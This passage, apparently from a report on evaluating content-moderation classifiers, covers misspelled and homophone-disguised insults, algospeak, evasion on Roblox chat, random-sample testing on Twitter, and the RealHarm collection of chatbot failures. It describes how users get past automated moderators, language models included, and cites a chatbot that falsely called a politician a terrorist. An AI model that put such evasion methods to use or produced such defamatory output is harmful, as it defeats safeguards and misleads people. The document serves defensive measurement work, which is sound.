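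Each case thus puts a real spelling into a real comment that was written without it. The cleaning also removed comments whose writers had altered a word themselves, which would have been the most realistic cases.

Five paid workers checked each case. They saw the clean and altered sentences side by side, clicked on the altered word and rated its quality, and the team blocked workers who couldn't find it. In *NoisyHate* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, these checks reduced 2,120 cases to 1,707 and then to 1,339. More than a third of the cases failed, which suggests that a spelling someone has used can still look wrong in another sentence. Because the workers could see the original, the checks don't show that readers would understand the remaining cases without it. MTTM's annotators had to judge each variant without seeing the original.

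Perspective's accuracy fell from 81.4% on the clean comments to 67.2% on the altered ones. All the comments are toxic, so accuracy here is recall, and the test doesn't measure how often Perspective would flag harmless comments with unusual spelling. The team also included rarer kinds of alteration more often than people use them. The 67.2% therefore applies to the team's chosen mixture and the version of Perspective available at the time.

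Le and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect in a different test. Perspective's score on 200 toxic comments fell from 95% to 90% when mined spellings replaced a random quarter of each sentence, and to 82% when they replaced half. (The paper calls this score precision, but on a set of only toxic comments it would have to be recall.)

Neither study shows that people chose these spellings to get past a classifier. The dataset card's example changes "damn" to "daaammnnn" in a comment about how the writer feels, and people often stretch words for emphasis. The comment scores 0.7 for toxicity but only 0.2 for insult, so a forum that bans insults would probably allow both versions.

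### Disguised insults in Chinese

Many Chinese characters sound similar, so people can disguise a word by swapping its characters for others with a similar pronunciation. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected comments from the social platform RedNote in which users did this. In one example, the written sentence means "This building is sheltered from the wind", but it sounds like the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both interpreted the sentence literally and classified it as harmless.

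The paper's abstract describes all 500 comments in the collection as offensive, but its table lists 250 offensive and 250 harmless ones. The harmless comments contain the same kinds of replacement, usually as wordplay or typing errors. The last column gives the F1 score of QwQ-32B, one of the two best models tested.

| Replacement | Offensive | Harmless | F1, QwQ-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another Chinese character | 169 | 183 | 0.593 |
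| Latin letters | 50 | 37 | 0.842 |
| Digits | 13 | 19 | 0.815 |
| A mixture | 18 | 11 | 0.710 |

o3-mini had the best overall F1 score, 0.672. It caught 54.4% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones. These models are now old, and the slices for digits and mixtures are small. Still, most models did worst when a Chinese character was replaced with another, which leaves the disguised text looking like ordinary Chinese.

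Adding the pronunciation in Latin letters to the prompt raised GPT-4o's recall from 43.6% to 50.0% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 52.4% to 58.0%, with only two or three more harmless comments flagged.

Guo and colleagues built the collection because earlier Chinese tests used programs that produced simple, predictable replacements and missed the more inventive ones. Such programs can have good realism but poor coverage.

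### Evasion that no single text contains

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger Chinese collection of 5,002 texts that had passed moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. Five moderation experts recorded each text's original meaning and how its writer had disguised it. The texts are real evasions because they all passed moderation, but the collection omits evasions that nobody reported and attempts that moderation caught. It also has no harmless texts.

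For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues recorded public chat in four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, rather than relying on reports. They extracted about 2 million messages from the video. To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had filtered before.

These users kept changing their methods. They altered spellings, used code words, and split messages over several lines so that no single line was objectionable. A suite of single texts, such as HateCheck, does not cover split messages, however many spellings it includes.

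*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) presents 700 examples of algospeak, coded or altered wording meant to get past automated moderation. The examples were written for the study, not collected from users. People altered 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven categories and at five strengths. In tests with seven language models, stronger disguises were harder to detect but also harder to understand. This tradeoff limits how far evaders can go if they want to reach readers, but the tests used only language models as readers, and a group that shares a code may understand far more.

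### How quickly the forms change

Coded vocabulary can become outdated without any change in spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms and users replace them with altered or coded ones. Images and sounds can also convey the message. K-pop imagery, for example, was less commonly associated with pro-eating disorder content before the early 2020s, so a dataset collected before then would contain little of it.

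Few studies seem to have measured how fast wording changes. The Roblox study shows that the fastest changes can happen within a conversation, as users altered their wording after a message was filtered. But a new form that one person tries once matters less to a test suite than one that spreads.

The forum could measure the change for itself. Its developers would save a copy of the suite at the start of each quarter, then at the end count the share of newly reported evasions that used a spelling or code word in that copy. If the January copy contains 80% of the evasions reported from January to March but only 60% of those reported from April to June, it is losing coverage. The developers should keep the same reporting rules, because a new complaint button could also change the result.

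### Estimating what a sample has missed

This method works because the copy is older than the reports. If the developers instead built the suite from 200 reports and measured its coverage on the same 200, they would get 100%. The Good-Turing estimate uses those 200 reports to approximate the probability that the next one will contain something new.

Suppose the developers draw 200 evasion reports at random and sort them into families. Thirty of the reports are the only one of their family. If someone removed one of the 200 at random, there would be a 30 in 200 chance that the remaining 199 contained nothing from its family. The next report is in almost the same position relative to the 200 already collected, so

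$$\Pr(\text{next report is from an unseen family}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of families that appear exactly once and *N* is the number of reports. A suite with every family in the sample would therefore cover about 85% of reported evasion by volume.

If another 12 families appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. The 15% could come from one fairly common missing family or a hundred very rare ones, so it doesn't show how many families are missing. The 15% is also a share of reported evasion, not of all posts, most of which may contain no abuse.

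Families that appear only once are useful evidence even without a calculation. Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues stopped adding users when they found no new categories, and they acknowledge that this common rule, called saturation, can miss rare categories. If researchers stop after 20 users in a row reveal nothing new, the chance that the next user does could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 users in a row would reveal nothing new about 5% of the time.

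### Why 15% may be far too low

The calculation assumes that the reports are a random sample of the evasion the forum cares about. But members can report only what they notice. Suppose 40% of evasive posts use code words that outsiders don't recognize, so nobody reports them, and the 15% is right for the other 60%. The chance that the next evasive post belongs to a family the developers haven't seen is then

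$$0.6 \times 15\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 49\%.$$

Reading more reports would not reveal the 40%. The developers could sample posts whether or not they were reported and ask people who know the community's slang to read them, though even these readers won't recognize every code.

Reports can also come in clusters. If one member posts 50 comments with the same trick, the 200 reports contain much less information than reports of comments by 200 different people would. Taking at most one report per commenter's account helps, unless the same person has several accounts.

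The estimate also assumes that people will keep evading the classifier in the same ways, but the developers collect the reports in order to block those ways. Suppose 80 of the 200 reports are character swaps, and the next version of the classifier catches them all. If half of the people who wrote them switch to a kind of evasion the developers have never seen, the share from unseen families rises from 15% to about 35%. The developers can check for this by comparing the estimate with the share they see after the release. If they expected 15% and find 35%, people have probably adapted.

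The most awkward assumption concerns the families themselves, because the developers decide what counts as one. They could sort the same 200 reports in several ways:

| What counts as a family | Reports that are the only one of their family | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altered spelling, coded words or anything else | 2 | 1% |
| Each kind of alteration | 30 | 15% |
| Each exact spelling | 140 | 70% |

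Published collections differ just as widely in how finely they sort texts. Guo and colleagues use four types for 500 comments, while Jian and colleagues divide 5,002 texts into 229 clusters by meaning and kind of disguise. A fixed list of types can also make the Good-Turing estimate useless. The rarest of Guo and colleagues' four types has 29 comments, so no type appears just once and the estimate is 0%, but only because they didn't collect comments that fell outside the list.

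A family is useful for testing a classifier if the classifier tends to catch or miss its members together. The developers can check this by training a classifier on some members of a family and testing it on the others. If training on "id1ot" and "idi0t" also helps it catch "1diot", then replacing letters with digits is a reasonable family. If that training doesn't help it catch "id!ot", symbols need their own family. The developers should settle the families before they count, since merging a few rare ones afterwards would lower the estimate without adding any cases to the suite.

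## Hate speech moderation on Twitter: testing on ordinary posts

The forum can avoid the reporting bias of complaints by drawing posts at random and having people label all of them. Because most posts are harmless, finding enough abuse this way takes a lot of labeling. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this with 540,000 tweets, which they call the largest manual labeling effort in hate speech research so far.

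### Sampling one day of tweets

The team started with the 375 million public tweets and retweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. After dropping the retweets, they drew 30,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages, and another 30,000 from each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). For each of these twelve groups, they also drew 15,000 tweets with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares each received in its first ten minutes. These weighted samples are closer to what people see than the random samples, which represent what people post.

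Three native speakers labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under the policy Twitter had at the time. As in HateCheck, hateful tweets attack a protected group. Offensive tweets contain insults or profanity but don't target such a group, so the policy didn't prohibit them. Each tweet received the majority label, and the first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labeled hateful. Agreement between annotators was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

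On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. That is still about 225,000 new hateful tweets a day in those languages.

### Why precision falls on ordinary posts

For a classifier with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, precision at prevalence *π* is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the forum's classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table compares 100,000 posts from a balanced test suite with 100,000 ordinary posts, of which 0.5% are harmful.

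| | Balanced suite | Ordinary posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful posts | 50,000 | 500 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 45,000 | 450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 500 | 995 |
| Precision | 99% | 31% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, but on the forum more than two in three flagged posts are harmless. At Twitter's average prevalence of 0.29%, precision would be 21%.

To reach 90% precision on the forum with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about one harmless post in 2,000. A suite with as many harmless cases as HateCheck (1,165) is too small to confirm such a low rate, because even a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 390. Contrast cases are also deliberately difficult, so a classifier's false positive rate on them will usually be higher than on ordinary posts.

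*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper about the same day of tweets, reports average precision, which summarizes a classifier's precision at every level of recall. Across models and languages, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on random tweets.

Much of this drop would happen even if the classifiers ranked hateful posts equally well everywhere. Ranking texts at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of hate, which is 69% on the English HateCheck and averages 0.7% on these tweets. (*HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate, so its prevalence is higher than 0.29%.) The three scores therefore don't measure how much harder the tweets are to classify. But the result on ordinary tweets is the relevant one for a platform that wants to remove posts automatically.

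### Offensive posts that are not hateful

In the 2026 study, the team tested Perspective API, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1, and popular open classifiers. Perspective had the highest average precision among the classifiers that give scores in all eight languages, but its results varied widely.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Violent ones among these | Perspective, average precision |
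|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 181 | 14 | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 25 | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 4 | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| German | 74 | 6 | 12% |
| English | 58 | 1 | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 2 | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 2 | 21% |

Prevalence alone can't explain these differences. Portuguese had the fewest hateful tweets but the third-best score, while Turkish, which Perspective doesn't support, had the second-most hateful tweets and the worst score.

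No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, a newer and more capable model, answered yes or no instead of giving a score. It had high recall but very low precision, though the team tried only one prompt.

Offensive but non-hateful tweets were the largest source of false positives. They made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores, averaged across languages. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, a weakness that HateCheck's counter speech slices had already revealed.

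A suite can include offensive contrast cases, but their number is a design choice. In *HateDay*, the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Suppose a platform has ten offensive posts for every hateful one, and its classifier flags 90% of the hateful posts and 10% of the offensive ones. For every 100 hateful posts on the platform, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 100 offensive ones, so its precision would be below 50% even if it never flagged a neutral post.

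Under a policy that bans all insults, many of these flags would be correct, and precision could be much higher.

### Simulating human review

The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. The team therefore simulated a system in which a classifier chooses tweets for people to review:

1. The best classifier for each language scores every tweet. The simulation multiplies this score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's engagement (likes, replies and shares) in its first ten minutes.
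2. Moderators start with the highest results. Each person reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people review each tweet, so every moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day.
3. The simulation assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review, and counts the tweet's engagement as prevented exposure.

The number of moderators comes from a report the company published in 2023. The team assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech, based on that category's share of human moderation decisions in 2024. With this staffing, moderation prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with reported numbers. The reductions were substantial in English, French and German, and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

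The 24.5% figure comes from the simulation. On Twitter itself, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the random samples were gone five months after posting, though users may have deleted some of them. Account suspensions, which are certainly the company's decision, accounted for 8.6 percentage points of the 20.4%.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that moderators never misjudge a hateful tweet, although the study's annotators often disagreed. It also uses the first ten minutes of engagement both to choose tweets and to measure the benefit. That engagement has already happened by the time moderators see a tweet, so the result depends on later exposure following the same pattern.

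Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators if three people reviewed every tweet, but only about 7,200 if one did. The team estimates the annual cost at 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue with three reviewers per tweet and 2.6% with one.

The forum can use its own classifier in the same way. A precision of 31% is far too low for automatic removal, but about one in three of the flagged posts a moderator reviews will be harmful.

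### How many posts the forum must label

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the forum has to label about 20,000 random posts to find 100 harmful ones. If the classifier catches 90 of the 100, its estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The same sample contains about 19,900 harmless posts, so it gives a much more precise false positive rate. A rate of 1% would have a margin of error of only 0.14 points.

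Slices of the harmful posts need even larger samples. If one harmful post in 20 contains a character swap, finding 100 such posts takes about 400,000 random posts. Finding 100 tweets with violent hate speech would take about as many, since they made up only 0.025% of tweets.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, look for a cheaper way to estimate recall. The Digital Services Act is an EU law that requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, which they interpret as precision and recall. In simulations, they found that stratified sampling with trained classifiers estimates recall efficiently. The forum could divide its posts into groups by classifier score, label a larger share of the groups likely to contain abuse, and scale up the results:

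| Classifier score | Posts | Labeled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold | 1,445 | 500 | 156 | 451 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 2,500 | 20 | 40 |
| Lower | 93,555 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 451 out of 491, or 92%. With 5,000 labels, the forum has found 176 harmful posts, compared with about 25 in a simple random sample of the same size. But a single harmful post found in the last group's sample would represent about 47 harmful posts and lower the estimate to 84%. Posts using a new evasion that the classifier misses completely would fall in this group, so the forum shouldn't cut labeling there too much.

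### What random samples miss

Severe harms can be so rare that even a large random sample contains too few examples to measure how well a classifier detects them. The 30,000 random English tweets included one violent hateful tweet, so a classifier's recall on violent English hate could only be 0% or 100%.

New evasions are rare at first. If a new code word appears in one post out of 50,000, a sample of 20,000 posts has about a two in three chance of missing it. The Good-Turing estimate of unseen variant families works better on a random sample than on complaints, but it can't identify the missing families.

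Harm that annotators don't recognize is harder to deal with, because a larger sample doesn't help. If all three Twitter annotators missed a coded slur, the tweet counted as harmless and the first author didn't check it. A classifier that allowed this tweet would be scored as correct. Suppose the forum's posts include 700 harmful ones. The annotators recognize 500 of them, and the classifier catches 450 of those 500. Neither the annotators nor the classifier recognize the other 200. The forum would measure a recall of 90%, but the true recall is 64%.

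The forum also has to sample posts before its classifier acts on them. If it samples only what is still online, it will leave out the abuse the classifier has already caught, and so underestimate recall.

### Testing on documented failures

Incident records can contain severe or unusual cases that a random sample would probably miss. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *RealHarm* from such records. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents with chatbots and similar applications, and kept 68 conversations for which credible evidence of the exchange was public. They then made a contrast case for each conversation by rewriting only the chatbot's replies to make them safe.

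The team tested ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general language models. They calculated false positive rates by dividing by the number of flagged conversations instead of the number of safe ones, so the table gives counts.

| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
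| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

Of the ten moderation systems, LLM Guard flagged the most failures, but it also flagged more than half of the safe versions. The three general models look much better, partly because their prompts contained RealHarm's list of hazards, while most of the other systems enforce different policies.

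More than a third of the incidents that the team reviewed involved false or invented information, which Perspective doesn't check for, so its result of 7 out of 68 doesn't mean that it catches only a tenth of toxic text. In one incident, a Meta chatbot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A classifier would need facts about her to identify the answer as false.

For systems that can't process a whole conversation, the team checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the failures, but only the chatbot's in the safe versions. These systems therefore had more chances to flag something in the failures.

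### Why incident records are a biased sample

An incident gets into RealHarm only if someone notices it, keeps evidence and makes it public. Almost 90% of the incidents mainly damaged a company's reputation. Le Jeune and colleagues think this is probably because the collection relies on public reports. They also advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose chatbots have 10,000 failures in a year, most of them in private conversations that nobody publishes:

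| Kind of failure | All failures | In the incident log | Share the guard catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publicly embarrassing | 1,000 | 50 | 80% |
| Harmful in private | 9,000 | 10 | 20% |

The guard would catch 42 of the 60 failures in the log (70%), but 2,600 of all 10,000 (26%). A larger log collected in the same way wouldn't correct this error.

The log also omits failures that an existing guard prevented. If a company's guard reliably blocks threats, the log will contain few incidents involving threats, and a test based on those incidents will not reflect that success.

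### Bounds from a platform's own records

Platforms also have appeals and user reports, which are another kind of biased record. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, propose using these records to bound precision and recall instead of estimating their exact values. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no empirical results.

The method needs four numbers, here with values for the forum if it automatically removes every post its classifier flags:

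| Symbol | Meaning | Forum |
|---|---|---:|
| *D* | Automatic removals | 1,445 |
| *R* | Removals that the forum reversed after an appeal | 100 |
| *C* | Posts that the forum first left up, then removed after a report | 10 |
| *b* | Share of removals that may be wrong under a target set in advance | 5% |

Every justified reversal reveals a wrongful removal, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If at most a share *ε* of the reversals had other reasons, such as goodwill, then

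$$\text{precision} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D}.$$

With *ε* = 0, the forum's precision is at most 93%, so it has missed its 95% target.

Posts that the forum removed after a report similarly give a minimum number of misses. If at most a share *δ* of them weren't real misses, then

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T + (1-\delta)C},$$

where *T* is the number of correct removals. The forum doesn't know *T*, but with *ε* = 0 it can't exceed *D* − *R*, or 1,345. With *δ* = 0, recall is therefore at most 99.3%.

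Both limits are correct but far from the classifier's true precision of 31% and recall of 90%. This is because most members whose posts were wrongly removed didn't appeal successfully, and other members reported few of the posts the classifier missed.

Agarwal and colleagues give a larger example with one million removals, 47,000 reversals and 140,000 confirmed misses. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, which exceeds a 3% limit, and recall is at most about 87%. The share of wrong removals would still exceed the limit unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

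The people who appeal don't have to be typical. If only the most confident members appeal, *R* will be smaller and the limit looser, but it will still be valid. The method does depend on several other assumptions:

- Each reversal must concern one of the *D* removals and count only once.
- The second review must use the same evidence, policy and standard as the original decision.
- The platform must set its target before it knows the results, and independently of the appeals.
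- For the recall limit, *D* must include every removal of harmful content in the slice, whichever system made it.

The last assumption could easily be false. If another system had correctly removed two million more posts from the same slice in the large example, the recall limit would rise from 87% to 95.5%, and the platform might have met a 95% target after all.

Finding no violation of the target doesn't prove that the platform met it, since members may not have appealed. If members can appeal only 2% of removals, appeals can never reveal an error rate above 3%. A platform could also make its record look better by rejecting more appeals.

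Comparing the reversals with an audit doesn't solve this. In an audit, experts check a random sample of removals, and the platform uses the results to calculate an upper limit for the total number of wrongful removals. If that limit is valid 97.5% of the time, genuine reversals will exceed it at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the classifier is, because more errors also raise the limit. Reversals above the limit therefore suggest a problem with the audit or the records and don't show that the classifier is bad.

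### Putting the evidence together

To estimate real performance, the forum can use a random sample to find out how common each kind of abuse is and a suite to measure recall on the rarer kinds. Suppose its sample of 20,000 posts contains 100 harmful ones:

| Kind of abuse | Posts in the sample | Recall in the suite | Expected catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 85 | 96% | 81.6 |
| Character swaps | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
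| Added spaces | 3 | 35% | 1.1 |
| All | 100 | | 89.9 |

Three posts with added spaces are too few to measure recall on that family, but the suite has many more. The developers can check the combined estimate against the classifier's decisions on the 100 posts. If the classifier caught 90, the suite's results seem to carry over to real posts. If it caught only 75, the suite's cases are probably easier than what members write.

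An incident log can reveal abuse that is missing from the table. Suppose a complaint tells the developers about a new code word. The log doesn't show how common the word is, but they can search the 20,000 posts for it. If they find ten harmful posts that the annotators labeled harmless and the classifier allowed, recall falls from 90 out of 100 to 90 out of 110, or 82%. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that such posts were at most about 3% as common as the known harmful ones when they took the sample. They would need a newer sample to see whether the word has spread since.
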